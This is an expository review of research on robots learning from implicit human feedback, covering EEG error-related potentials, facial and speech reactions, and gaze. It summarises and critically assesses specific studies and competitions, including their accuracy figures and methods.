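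One remedy is to slow the robot down. Xu and colleagues' agent made one move every 1.5 seconds, so each brain response could be matched to a single move. That works for a game, but few people would want to work with a robot arm that paused after every small movement.

The robot can also give the same reward to everything it did before the reaction. If one step in a ten-step route caused the surprise, all ten get −1. The estimated value of each of the other nine recovers only if that step also appears in routes that nobody reacts to. If two steps always occur together, no amount of this feedback can show which one caused the surprise.

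### Learning what gestures mean

Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, avoided most of this problem by having a robot arm make one movement per reward. The robot learned what people's hand gestures meant, with live EEG as its only source of reward. Seven people worked with a simulated arm and seven with a real one; two people did both. A sensor recorded which way the palm faced and how far the hand was closed, and the arm then moved left, right or forward.

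People could recognize a wrong movement at different moments, so the decoder examined two overlapping windows of EEG. The robot received a reward of 1 if the decoder detected no ErrP in either window and 0 otherwise. Using two windows makes misses rarer and false alarms more common. If the windows were independent and each had error rates of 0.2, the miss rate would fall to 0.04 and the false-alarm rate would rise to 0.36. Their sum would still be 0.4, so the average difference in reward between correct and wrong movements wouldn't change. But the researchers had designed the learning algorithm to give more weight to positive feedback, and they wanted that feedback to be reliable.

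For each possible movement, the algorithm predicted the reward from the measurements of the hand. It added a bonus for movements it had little experience with, then chose the movement with the highest total. The bonus made the robot try unfamiliar movements early on.

The decoder's balanced accuracy was 91% with the simulated arm and 90% with the real one. The simulated arm made the right movement in 89% of 90 trials and the real one in 92% of 60, compared with 33% for random choices. However, before each session the researchers had trained the robot on another person's gestures with simulated, perfect feedback. The simulated arm made fewer mistakes in the second half of the session than in the first, which suggests that it kept learning. Some of this improvement may have come from the shrinking bonus, which makes the robot experiment less regardless of feedback. Better evidence of learning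 from feedback comes from one participant who also tried the system without the prior training. The decoder's balanced accuracy was 85% in that test, and the researchers report that learning was stable.

With the real arm, missed errors seemed to do the most harm. The two people with the lowest hit rates, 50% and 57%, had the robots that made the most mistakes. But these rates are based on only six and seven mistakes, so one or two more detections would have changed them a lot.

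Participants with the real arm chose their own gestures, so a gesture meant whatever the person intended. If the arm moved left when someone meant right, the movement was wrong by definition. An ErrP was therefore a good reason for the robot to change its behavior.

People may also change what they want. In *Flexible online adaptation of learning strategy using EEG-based reinforcement signals*, Kim, Kirchner and Kirchner had eight people start with three gestures and later add a fourth, for moving the arm upward. A sound played after 30 trials, and from then on they could introduce the new gesture whenever they liked. The EEG was again live, and an ErrP now gave the robot a reward of −0.25 instead of 0. The robot learned the new gesture, and its progress was related to how well the decoder worked.

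Adding a gesture is easier than changing what an old one means. The algorithm gives old and new feedback equal weight, so if the "left" gesture came to mean "right", the new feedback would have to outweigh everything the robot had learned before.

The robot can also misread the gesture itself. In *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning* (2020), which also used live EEG, some people began closing their hands before finishing a gesture, without realizing it. A closed hand was part of the signal for "forward". Suppose a person signals left, but the sensor records right and the robot moves right. The robot has responded correctly to the recorded gesture, but the person sees a mistake. A decoder that detects the person's ErrP then penalizes the robot for correctly matching the "right" gesture with a move to the right. If the decoder misses the ErrP, the two errors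 cancel out and the robot learns the correct match.

With two gestures, a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time and a decoder that is wrong 20% of the time would give misleading feedback in 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of trials. The robots still learned successfully for everyone who started with a pretrained robot and for all but one of those who started with a robot that wasn't pretrained. Pretraining made learning faster, but the robots without it were less affected by changes during the session.

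When the robot misreads a gesture, the person's reaction again reflects a mistaken belief, in this case that the robot saw the gesture they meant to make. More training on the person's reactions won't fix the sensor, but the robot could show the person which gesture it recorded.

### Using brain responses to get started

Akinola, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals*, left the brain signal out of the final reward. Seven people watched a simulated wheeled robot try to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Every 1.5 seconds, the robot turned left, turned right or moved forward 30 centimeters.

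The researchers first recorded EEG for 20 minutes to train each person's decoder. For the next 25 minutes, they decoded the person's responses live, which produced about 1,000 judgments of the robot's actions. They trained a small neural network on these judgments to predict which actions the person would accept in each situation. The robot then continued training without the person, using a sparse reward of +100 for reaching the goal, −100 for a collision and −1 for every other step. At first it followed the network's predictions in 80% of its attempts, but this fell to zero by the middle of training.

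With the sparse reward alone, the robot failed to learn the task. Adding the advice let it learn for five of the seven people, whose decoders were between 60% and 67% accurate, but didn't help for the other two, whose decoders were 56% and 57% accurate. The researchers found a similar limit when they simulated observers who were right 55%, 60% or 70% of the time, with 60% being enough to be useful.

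This small difference in accuracy matters because the reward gap is already narrow. If misses and false alarms are equally common, the gap is 0.4 at 60% accuracy and 0.2 at 55%. By the same standard as before, a robot would need about 200 tries of each action at 55%, compared with 48 at 60%. A robot would soon use up 1,000 judgments if they were spread over many positions in a room.

This method would also limit the damage from the mechanic's mistaken expectation. The robot would try the aisle more often at first, because the detour had produced ErrPs. But it would lose 100 points each time it hit the wall, and once the advice had faded out, it should settle on the detour. However, it would also ignore any reasonable objection that the task reward didn't cover, such as the mechanic's dislike of waiting.

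To train their decoders, Akinola and colleagues had to know the best action at every step, which they computed with a path-finding algorithm. But if the best action is already known, there is less need for a person to teach the robot. Xu and colleagues tried to get around this by training a decoder on a simple game called Catch and using it in a maze game. In Catch, a cart has to be under an egg when it lands, so the right move is obvious. A decoder trained on Catch had an AUROC of 0.81 in the maze game, compared with 0.89 for one trained on the maze itself.

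They also collected all the feedback for their method before the agent began learning. Five people watched up to 20 complete runs through the maze while the researchers recorded their EEG. The researchers assumed that people were more likely to accept moves they thought were better, and used the decoded responses to estimate how good each person thought each move was. They turned these estimates into an extra reward. Its weight fell from 3 to 1.1 after 80 rounds of training and to 0.15 after 240, so wrong feedback had less and less influence.

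The software agent learned 2.25 times as fast with EEG as without it. It used an average of 506 brain responses per person, whereas a version that received feedback at every step used 2,070. At 1.5 seconds per move, a person would need to watch for about 13 minutes to produce 506 responses and 52 minutes to produce 2,070. The recording sessions lasted less than 15 minutes per game, so the version with feedback at every step presumably reused recorded responses.

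### Brain responses compared with key presses

A person who is already watching the robot could press a key when it does something wrong. Xu and colleagues had online workers label every move in the maze as right or wrong. At 1.5 seconds per move, the workers correctly labelled 74% of right moves and only 53% of wrong ones, after the researchers had excluded everyone who labelled fewer than half the moves. Unlabelled moves seem to have counted as mistakes. EEG did better, but the EEG participants were in a laboratory, while the workers were anonymous people at home who may have paid less attention.

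Vukelić, Bui and colleagues (2023), in *Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training*, made a closer comparison between feedback from EEG and from key presses. They used Akinola and colleagues' method to teach a simulated robot arm to carry a yellow block past obstacles to a red one. Three people gave feedback through live EEG and three by pressing "y" or "n". The EEG headset had 20 dry electrodes, which are quicker to put on because they need no gel.

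The brain responses sped up learning significantly, and the resulting robot performed about as well as the one trained with key presses. But with three people in each group, a fairly large difference could have gone unnoticed. The method may also hide differences in feedback quality, because the robot finishes its training on the task reward alone.

A green arrow showed participants the best direction for each movement, which made it easy to tell right movements from wrong ones. But the experiment provides little evidence of what people would have expected the arm to do without the arrow. Someone with no opinion about the best route could still produce an ErrP because the arm moved against the arrow.

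### A simulated arm and replayed brain responses

In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) of Korea University applied ErrP rewards to a harder task with continuous movements. They simulated an arm that had to pick up a can and carry it past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. The arm's total reward combined the reward from the brain signal, 1 − p, with a reward for success and a penalty for collisions.

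During training, the researchers replayed EEG to the decoder from 12 people who had watched a different robot in an earlier experiment, and nobody watched this arm. The decoders were usually between 70% and 90% accurate.

Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts. It never succeeded with the sparse reward alone. With a detailed, hand-designed reward based on how closely the arm followed an ideal path, it succeeded in 54%. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 40 percentage points for the two more successful methods.

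The paper doesn't explain how the researchers decided which recording to play after which movement. If their software picked an error recording whenever the arm did something wrong, then the judgment came from the software and the EEG only added realistic noise. If the recordings had no connection to the movements, they contained no information about the task. In either case, the experiment tests how much noise a learning algorithm can tolerate. It can't show that the arm learned how close people wanted it to come to the cereal box, because none of the 12 people ever saw the box. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, a master's thesis on the same work, also describes the EEG as replayed.

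In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang used the same recordings with a simulated arm that had seven joints. They changed the reward to 0.5 − p, trained the arm for longer and varied the weight α:

| Weight of brain reward (α) | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
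| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

The arm performed better with a moderate weight but worse with a large one. At α = 0.5, it had the fewest collisions and the fewest successes, as one would expect if it had become too cautious. But the average number of collisions rose and fell with no clear pattern, and its standard deviation was between 9 and 16, so the low average at 0.5 may be due to chance.

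The earlier paper found the opposite about large weights. It compared weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and 0.7 worked best. The two experiments used different reward formulas and training times, so it isn't clear why their results disagree. Anyone using this method would probably have to find a suitable weight for each new task by trial and error.

### When the person and the robot both adapt

In most of these experiments, the person knew the right answer. Ehrlich and Cheng (2018), in *Human-agent co-adaptation using error-related potentials*, studied a task in which the person and the robot had to arrive at an answer together. Their experiment also comes closer than the others to using ErrPs as evidence of a person's mental model.

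Participants sat facing Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimeters tall. A metal Buddha head, a circuit board and a bunch of brain-shaped keychains were between them. In each round, the robot secretly picked one of the objects and shifted its gaze between the objects and the person every 0.4 seconds. The person tried to guess the object from the robot's gaze and pressed a key. One of three lights on the robot's forehead then revealed the answer.

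If the robot's answer didn't match the person's guess, the person's brain should produce an ErrP. The robot had picked an object and reported it truthfully, so it hadn't failed in any ordinary sense. The person had misread its gaze, and the ErrP was a sign that their model of the robot had led them to a wrong prediction. The robot changed its gaze, although it could have used model reconciliation instead by explaining how it chose where to look.

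#### How the robot learned

The robot could look at the chosen object, either of the two other objects, or the person. For each of these four places, it had four probabilities for where to look next, including staying put. All 16 probabilities started at 25%, so the robot's gaze initially gave no clue about which object was chosen.

The light made the onset of the response easy to determine, but the robot still couldn't tell which of its gaze shifts had misled the person. There were about 15 of them in an average round. Ehrlich and Cheng therefore updated all of them at once:

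new probability = old probability + 0.1 × R × number of times the shift occurred

R was +1 if the decoder found no ErrP and −1 if it found one. The robot then raised any values below 0 to 0, lowered any above 1 to 1, and rescaled each set of four to add up to 1. Suppose the robot looked from the person to the chosen object three times, made no other shifts from the person, and the decoder found no ErrP. The probability of that shift would rise from 0.25 to 0.55, or 0.42 after rescaling. If the decoder found an ErrP, the probability would fall to zero. These changes are large for a single round, so a decoding error could undo a lot of progress.

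The researchers trained each person's decoder on 150 earlier rounds in which the robot's gaze didn't adapt. The robot strongly favored the chosen object in these rounds, and people could guess it more than 95% of the time. To produce enough errors, they had the robot give a false answer in 30% of rounds.

#### What happened

The researchers excluded three of the 16 people with usable recordings because their decoders performed no better than chance. The other 13 each played four games of 50 rounds, and the robot went back to gazing at random at the start of each game. The decoders classified live EEG correctly 81.8% of the time on average. In the first game, they caught 75% of wrong guesses and raised false alarms on 13.5% of right ones. The average rewards for right and wrong guesses therefore differed by about 1.24 out of a possible 2.

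The median share of correct guesses rose from chance level, about 33%, to between 70% and 90% within 10 to 40 rounds, or one to four minutes. People also needed 15–27% fewer gaze shifts before they guessed.

Ehrlich and Cheng counted a game as successful if the person guessed at least 70% correctly in three consecutive blocks of ten rounds. Ten of the 13 people had at least one successful game, but only 16 of the 39 games in which people pressed keys were successful. In some games, guesses improved and then got worse again. The researchers suggest that the fast learning rate may have made the robot too sensitive to decoding errors.

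People whose decoders were more accurate tended to guess better, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.79 in the first two games. This relationship is partly automatic, because the decoder recognized right guesses better than wrong ones, so its accuracy rose whenever people guessed well. But the three excluded people's robots received nearly useless feedback, and their guesses didn't noticeably improve. This suggests that the brain signal mattered, though these people may also have been paying less attention.

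In the remaining game, people only watched and guessed silently. The robot still developed a recognizable gaze pattern in a few cases, so key presses may not be necessary. But without them, the researchers couldn't check whether the guesses were right.

#### Who learned from whom

Nobody can tell anything from a random gaze, so the guesses could improve only if the robot's gaze changed. The robot may have learned what the person expected, but the guesses could also have improved for another reason.

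Suppose the robot happens to look back and forth between the person and the circuit board, and the person happens to guess the circuit board. There is no ErrP, so the robot becomes more likely to repeat the pattern. The person remembers that the pattern meant the circuit board and looks out for it next time. After a few rounds, the person and the robot agree on what the pattern means, even though the person had no such expectation at the start. The ErrPs disappear, just as they would if the robot had discovered an expectation the person already had.

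The gaze patterns that emerged suggest that the robot adapted to people and that people also adapted to the robot. In eight cases, the robot learned to keep looking at the chosen object. It had done much the same during calibration, so people probably already expected it. In seven others, it looked back and forth between the object and the person, as if nodding. Participants hadn't seen this before, and Ehrlich and Cheng take it as evidence that people adapted to the robot.

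People's expectations may also have limited what the robot could learn. No pattern emerged in which the robot never looked at the chosen object, although such a pattern would be just as easy to read once the person had worked out the rule. In both patterns that did emerge, the robot looked at the chosen object more than at the others. People may have found this natural from the start, or learned it from the 150 calibration rounds.

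Mutual adaptation also makes the reward unstable. Most reinforcement learning methods assume that the average reward for an action in a given situation stays the same. Here, a gaze pattern that confused the person in round 5 might have been clear by round 30. Some robots settled on one pattern and later switched to another, perhaps because the person had changed strategy.

Even in a successful game, the robot had only a set of probabilities for moving its head, which had worked with one person after a particular history of guesses. It had no representation of what that person believed and couldn't have predicted how they would interpret a new gesture.

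Researchers could help separate the two kinds of learning by recording how the robot's gaze changed over a successful game and replaying the recording to new participants, whose EEG would not affect the gaze. If their guesses improved as quickly as the original person's, the gaze would have become easier for people in general to read or learn, and the original person's particular expectations would have mattered little. If the new participants did worse, the robot had probably adapted to something specific to the original person. Asking people between rounds what they thought the gaze meant would help show whether they had held that interpretation from the start.

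## Detecting surprise from faces and speech in the laboratory

A robot can also use a camera and a microphone to look for signs of surprise without attaching anything to the person. Facial reactions can last for several seconds, much longer than an error-related potential, so there is more time to detect them and their exact onset isn't needed. But people also smile, frown and talk for reasons unrelated to the robot, and they often don't show surprise when they feel it.

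### From video to an alarm

Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022), in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, trained a detector on the faces of people working with a robot arm. To record reactions to an error, they first had twenty-three people teach the arm, by guiding it by hand, to unpack a box of pasta from a crate. The arm then unpacked that box correctly, picked up a second one and dropped it.

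The teaching was a pretence, because the researchers had programmed every movement in advance, but it gave participants a clear idea of what the arm should do. Participants had also practiced with wooden blocks, so that they would be less likely to react just to seeing the arm move. The experimenter stayed out of the room because people show more reactions when one is present.

Two cameras filmed each participant, and the software used whichever had the better view of the face. Three times a second, OpenFace estimated the strength of 17 facial action units. A very small neural network used these 17 numbers to classify each moment separately as "error" or "no error", with a confidence between 0 and 1.

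A twitch can look like a reaction in a single moment, so the detector used a sliding window of 11 moments, or 3.67 seconds. It added up the confidence of all the moments classified as "error" and raised an alarm if the total reached 6. At a confidence of 1, this takes six moments, or two seconds. At 0.75 it takes eight moments, and at 0.5 there is no alarm because the total never exceeds 5.5. After an alarm, the detector took the earliest "error" moment in the window as an estimate of when the error began.

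### How well the detector carried over

Two people reviewed the videos frame by frame and found that participants' faces began to change an average of 0.5 seconds after the arm had clearly dropped the box. The reactions lasted nearly 12 seconds. Sixteen of the 17 action units differed in strength between error moments and other moments. The exception was the lowered brow, so the mechanic's frown might not have helped this detector.

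In tests on people left out of its training data, the detector identified every drop, typically after 3.25 seconds. Most of this delay came from waiting for enough evidence to build up in the window. It also raised 0.61 false alarms per trial.

These figures exclude four of the 23 participants. Two had no visible reaction, although they confirmed afterward that they had seen an error, and the detector missed both. The other two reacted whenever the arm picked something up, and the detector raised two false alarms for each.

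The researchers then ran the detector live, without retraining it, while five new people taught the arm to sort pipes and joints into bins. Each person saw three errors, such as the arm choosing the wrong bin or hitting a bin with an object. The detector missed 27% of the errors, and its typical delay rose to 5.98 seconds. It was quickest when the arm dropped something or hit a bin (2.17 seconds) and slowest when the arm failed to pick up an object that differed from the one in the lesson (8.48 seconds). These figures are rough because they come from only five people.

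People in the sorting task began to react, on average, 0.02 seconds before the coders were certain that an error was happening. Most of the errors developed gradually, so someone who saw the arm heading for the wrong bin could react before it let go. The reaction starts when the movement stops matching the person's prediction, which may be well before anything has gone wrong.

All the false alarms were reactions to something else the robot did, such as placing an object correctly. One participant made much the same face when the arm moved away after a correct placement as when it pushed the bin. Others looked relieved when the arm succeeded after an earlier mistake. These alarms are a problem for error detection but useful as evidence about a person's mental model, because someone who is relieved by a success presumably thought the robot might fail.

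### Asking the person

Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, dealt with this ambiguity by having the robot ask the person. Their facial detector, much like the earlier one, flagged a reaction if more than half of a four-second window looked like one. GPT-4, a language model, sorted everything the person said into requests, explicit reports of an error, answers to the robot, irrelevant talk, and remarks that might be a reaction to an error, such as "you missed it".

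A reaction counted only if the robot was moving at the time or had moved in the previous three seconds. After a reaction that counted, the robot paused and asked a yes-or-no question, such as "Is everything going according to plan?" It never asked directly whether it had made an error, because the researchers didn't want people to think it was error-prone. If the person said all was well, the facial detector became less sensitive for a while. If not, the robot apologized and carried out a preprogrammed recovery. People could also report an error at any time.

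The researchers analyzed data from 28 people. Half worked with this combined system, and the other half with a robot that relied only on spoken reports. Everyone first built a bench from pipes that the robot handed over on request. The robot once failed to grasp a pipe and once picked up the wrong one. In the second task, people told the robot how to sort objects into a box for food and a box for office supplies. It put a jar of nuts in with the office supplies, and it once paused for seven seconds while holding a pair of earbuds. The researchers included the pause because not everyone would regard it as an error.

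| Average detection delay | Assembly | Packing |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken reports only | 11.22 s | 6.74 s |
| Combined system, all detections | 8.98 s | 4.78 s |
| Combined system, detected reactions | 7.70 s | 5.44 s |
| Combined system, spoken reports | 9.77 s | 4.04 s |

Detected reactions accounted for 38.5% of the errors that the combined system caught in assembly and 53.8% in packing. Most of these reactions were facial, especially in packing (86%), even though the facial detector was trained only on an assembly task.

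The combined system detected errors about two seconds faster in both tasks, but not all of this gain came from reading people's reactions. In assembly, people who used it also reported errors aloud 1.45 seconds sooner than the other group did. Even if every detection had been as slow as these spoken reports, the system would have kept about two thirds of its 2.24-second advantage. In packing, users' spoken reports came even sooner than the reactions the system detected, although that difference could be due to chance.

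Stiber and colleagues think that the robot's questions encouraged people to speak up sooner. The system may instead have detected slow reporters' reactions before they spoke. The remaining spoken reports would then come mostly from quick reporters, and the average reporting time would fall even if nobody had changed their behavior. The evidence for quicker reports is also weaker in assembly than in packing, because the test statistic for assembly falls just short of significance in a two-tailed test, although the researchers describe the difference as significant.

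The delay for a detected reaction is counted only until the system flags it, so it leaves out the time needed to ask the question and hear the answer. That extra time matters less because the robot has already paused and can't make things worse while it waits for the answer.

The combined system caught every error in both tasks, while the other robot missed about 8% of the errors in the packing task. These figures cover only errors that participants listed afterward, so they exclude errors that nobody noticed. The researchers don't report how many of the robot's questions were unnecessary.

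#### What the answer adds

An unreliable surprise detector is much more useful if the robot asks the person a question after each alarm. Suppose there is a 33% chance that something is wrong after an alarm, and that people answer the question correctly 95% of the time. If the person says something is wrong, the probability of a problem rises to 90%. If they say everything is fine, it falls to about 3%. The robot also asks far less often than if it checked after every action.

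The question also brings out errors that people would have kept to themselves. One participant hadn't planned to report a mistake because they doubted the robot could fix it, and another felt uncomfortable telling the robot it was wrong. People who used the combined system rated its handling of errors at 6.25 out of 7, compared with 5 in the other group. They also liked the unnecessary questions, which made the robot seem aware of its own uncertainty. Each person took part in only one session of about 50 minutes, so they might have felt differently after a month.

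A yes-or-no answer can confirm that a person objects to something, but it still doesn't show whether the person or the robot was mistaken. If the robot noticed the mechanic's frown during the detour and asked whether everything was going to plan, the mechanic might well say no. A robot with this system would then apologize and start its recovery, even though it had chosen the right route.

However, people often said more than they had to. One participant explained that an object belonged in the food box, not the office box. A robot can learn from such an explanation what the person expected instead, which it can seldom learn from a facial reaction. If the mechanic said "you should have used the aisle", the robot could compare that with its reasons for avoiding the aisle and tell the mechanic about its arm.

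### Learning a task from people's faces

Facial reactions can also serve as rewards for a robot. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed doing this in two stages. Researchers first record people watching a task in which the value of every event is known, and train a network to predict that value from the viewers' faces. A robot then uses the network's predictions to learn a task whose rewards it hasn't been given.

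In their experiment, 17 people watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. It earned $6 for picking up a passenger and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. Participants' pay depended on the taxi's earnings. The researchers told participants only that they were recording reactions for research, not that a machine might learn from those reactions. The taxi pursued passengers, roadblocks or parked cars at random and sometimes switched targets on the way, partly to violate people's expectations.

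The six researchers first tried the task themselves, ranking the three kinds of object by value after watching participants' faces alongside a version of the game in which colored shapes hid what the objects were. They scored each ranking with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and 0 on average for random guessing. They averaged 0.21, with individual scores ranging from −0.18 to 0.57, so the faces contained useful information, but most of the researchers weren't good at reading it.

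The network used facial action units and head movements to estimate the probability that an event was worth +6, −1 or −5. These three values can be assigned to the three kinds of object in six ways, and the taxi kept a probability for each assignment. Suppose the taxi hits a roadblock, and the network estimates a 50% probability that the event was worth −5, 30% for −1 and 20% for +6. If all six assignments started equally likely, the two in which a roadblock is worth −5 rise from 17% to 25% each. The two in which it is worth −1 fall to 15% each, and the two in which it is worth +6 fall to 10% each. The taxi acted on whichever assignment was most likely.

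On recordings that the researchers had set aside, the network's rankings were significantly better than random guessing. The researchers also tested the network live with ten new people. The taxi did better than a randomly moving one in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven it ended up favoring an assignment that would make it behave optimally. The live test was informal because the COVID-19 pandemic had begun, so the researchers recruited friends and ran the sessions at home. These people weren't paid and hadn't practiced the game, which probably made their reactions less informative.

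The network also worked on a different task. Fourteen of the original participants had watched a real robot arm put cans, or sometimes the wrong objects, into a recycling bin. The researchers used the network to score how positive people's faces were during each of eight movements. When they averaged the scores across people, the ranking of the movements agreed fairly well with the true ranking (τ = 0.70). But the network had been trained on these same people's faces, and a robot at work would usually have only one or two faces to observe.

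The researchers also tried to train networks to predict other quantities, including surprise, which they defined as the difference between an action's value under the taxi's actual way of driving and its value under the best way. None of these networks predicted new data better than guessing the average. This result doesn't show that faces contain no information about expectations, because the definition measures how much the taxi's driving falls short, not what the person expected it to do. But the network that succeeded had learned to predict whether people liked an outcome rather than whether they expected it.

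### Public competitions

Detectors are hard to compare when each research group uses its own recordings, so the ERR@HRI competitions give every team the same data. The first competition, in 2024, used sessions in which a robot coached people on their well-being.

*ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) describes the next competition, which used almost 16 hours of conversation between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant. People planned trips, discussed capital punishment and tried to diagnose medical problems, among other tasks. Competitors were asked to detect 414 errors in which the system departed from its design, for instance by failing to respond. A separate problem was to detect 224 errors in which the system departed from what the user expected.

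This is close to the distinction between a failure and an expectation violation. However, the organizers identified the second kind of error by finding moments when users interrupted to correct the robot, so the data don't include cases where someone was surprised but said nothing.

The organizers also built a simple baseline detector for each problem, using facial, head and speech features. They tested the detectors on five people who weren't in the training data. The first detected 39.5% of system errors, with 163 false alarms, and the second detected 29% of user errors, with 97 false alarms. That means about one alarm in six was correct for system errors and one in 12 for user errors. Two teams beat the baselines on both problems, but the organizers' paper doesn't include their scores.

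Parreira, Spitale and colleagues (2026), in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge*, made the problem harder by supplying raw webcam video that people had recorded at home, with varied lighting and camera angles. In one set of recordings, 45 people watched videos of robots and humans, most of which included a failure. The task was to tell from a viewer's face whether the video they were watching included a failure. The baseline's balanced accuracy on new people was 50.4%, about chance.

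The other set comes closer to measuring expectations directly. Twenty-nine people watched videos that stopped just before the outcome and then predicted whether things would end well or badly. The task was to infer each prediction from about two seconds of video of the person's face. The actual outcome didn't matter, so a successful detector would detect what the person expected rather than whether the robot had failed. The baseline had an AUROC of 0.564, slightly better than chance, and the organizers tested it on just six people. Three teams entered the competition, and each beat at least one baseline, but again the paper doesn't include their scores.

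Entrants in these competitions still answer a yes-or-no question about each moment. *REPAIR-Bench* (Pioldi, Batra and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier work for this and for treating failures as unrelated events. A person's reaction to a third mistake presumably depends on how the robot handled the first two. The benchmark uses 214 interactions with 41 people to study how people perceive and respond to failures.

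### New people and familiar ones

A camera in front of a person can't see their face when they turn away, as a mechanic often would. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, tried a neckband with two small infrared cameras that point up at the chin and cheeks. Wearers first spent about five minutes copying expressions and head movements in front of a phone. A neural network learned from this session to reconstruct the whole face from the neckband's view.

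Thirty people then watched 30 short videos, of which ten showed robots failing, ten showed humans failing and ten showed no failure. The researchers discarded data from five people for reasons that included badly adjusted cameras and large earrings that swung into view. They trained detectors to tell moments after a failure from moments in the uneventful videos, and compared the neckband with a webcam:

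| Accuracy | On new people | On people whose data it had seen |
|---|---|---|
| Neckband | 65.8% | 84.7% |
| Webcam with OpenFace | 60.6% | 78.8% |

About 58% of the moments came from uneventful videos, so a detector that never reported a failure would have scored about 58%. Neither device improved much on that score when tested on new people. Detectors that used the raw images scored even lower.

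The results in the right-hand column look far better, and the detectors needed only 5% of a person's data, or about 15 seconds of footage. But the researchers picked these moments at random from the whole session. Most of the 30 videos probably contributed a few, so the detectors may have trained on moments very close to the ones in the test. They could then have learned how the person was sitting during a particular video instead of how the person reacts to failures. To rule this out, the researchers could have trained the detectors on some of the videos and tested them on the others.

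Stiber and colleagues ran a test similar to this fairer one in their 2022 sorting task. They trained their detector on one round from each person and tested it on that person's other rounds. This training shortened the delay by only 0.74 seconds. Training on a person's own face probably helps, but less than the neckband results suggest.

### Ambiguous faces and hidden reactions

Smiles are particularly hard to interpret because people may smile when they are pleased, amused or frustrated. Cui and colleagues found that their participants smiled a lot while watching the taxi, but about as readily after bad events as after good ones. Several earlier projects had treated every smile as approval. A robot trained on that reward might learn to drop things if people smiled when it did.

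Frowns and nods were more informative in the taxi experiment. Frowns tended to follow bad events and nods good ones, most often after about a second and a half. In the experiment where the arm dropped the pasta, however, the lowered brow was the only action unit that didn't distinguish errors from ordinary moments. People also lower their brows when they concentrate, which may explain why the movement was useful only in the taxi task.

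Faces also move for reasons unrelated to feelings, as when people squint in bright light, yawn or sneeze. *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* (Bremers, Pabst and colleagues, 2023) therefore advises researchers to look for correlations between expressions and failures without assuming that an expression has a fixed meaning. But a correlation found in one task or group of people may not hold in another.

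Reactions also vary between people. Stiber and colleagues note that an expression can mean different things in different cultures, though none of these experiments compared cultures. Most of the people whose reactions trained the taxi network were computer science students, with an average age of 20. Cui and colleagues warn that such a network may work badly for groups missing from its training data. A robot could then misjudge some people's expectations more often than others'.

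A better detector can't help if people's faces show no reaction. Janssens and colleagues also trained neural networks to find the moments in videos that Furhat's users had marked as mistakes. The best network had an AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. The same kind of network scored 0.78 when trained on short internet clips of people who looked obviously confused or neutral. It could recognize visible confusion, so the problem was probably that Furhat's users seldom showed any. Human viewers who tried the same task agreed with each other no more than expected by chance.

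In the 2022 experiments, by contrast, 26 of 28 people reacted visibly, perhaps because a falling box is sudden and they had just taught the arm how to carry it. Furhat's mistakes were lapses in conversation, which people often let pass when they talk with each other. A detector that works well on dropped objects may therefore fail on awkward remarks, even with the same person.

Asking for confirmation doesn't solve this problem if the robot asks only after it has detected a reaction. Janssens and colleagues suggest designing conversations to draw out feedback where the robot needs it. In the workshop, the robot could ask about the route because the detour is unusual, whether or not the mechanic frowns.

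## Gaze, hesitation and startle

Unlike most other reactions, gaze has a direction, so it can help a robot work out which part of its behavior caught someone's attention, and sometimes what they expected instead. For example, a mechanic whose face shows no surprise when a robot takes a detour may still glance at the empty aisle they expected it to use. Hesitation, startle and changes in pupil size lack this directional information, and each has several possible causes.

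### The origin of gaze-based failure detection

In *Gaze for Error Detection During Human-Robot Shared Manipulation*, Aronson and Admoni (2018) proposed using gaze to detect when something goes wrong while a person works with a robot. They had recorded 24 people using a joystick to make a robot arm spear food on a plate. People normally looked only at the tip of the robot's tool or at the food. When the arm blocked their view, they moved their heads to the side. When the arm's elbow got in the way of a movement, they looked at the elbow, which they almost never did otherwise. Each of these happened at least five times.

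The researchers suggested that a robot could learn where people normally look and treat any departure from that pattern as a warning. Designers then wouldn't have to foresee every kind of failure. Where the person looked could also help identify the problem. If someone looked at its elbow, the robot could briefly take over, rearrange its arm and return control.

They hadn't yet built such a detector, and two examples can't show how often people look in odd places when nothing is wrong. Unusual gaze may also have nothing to do with the robot, as in one of their hypothetical cases, where a friend in the hallway interrupts the person. In a follow-up, *Eye Gaze for Assistive Manipulation*, Aronson and Admoni (2020) described the aim as detecting when the user believes the robot's behavior has a problem. This description is more accurate, because the user may be wrong.

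### Measuring gaze

Researchers divide a scene into *areas of interest*, such as the robot's body, its gripper and the task. They can then count *gaze shifts* from one area to another and calculate the share of time a person spends looking at each.

*Transition entropy* measures how hard it is to predict where someone will look next. If πᵢ is the share of looks that fall on area i, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that the next look goes from i to j, then

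transition entropy = −Σᵢ πᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

Suppose the workshop has three areas of interest: the robot, the aisle and the engine. If the mechanic only looks back and forth between the robot and the aisle, the next look is always predictable and the entropy is 0 bits. If the mechanic is equally likely to look at either of the other two areas each time, the entropy is 1 bit. If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits. A puzzled mechanic could easily produce the first pattern, so low entropy doesn't mean that a person is calm or satisfied.

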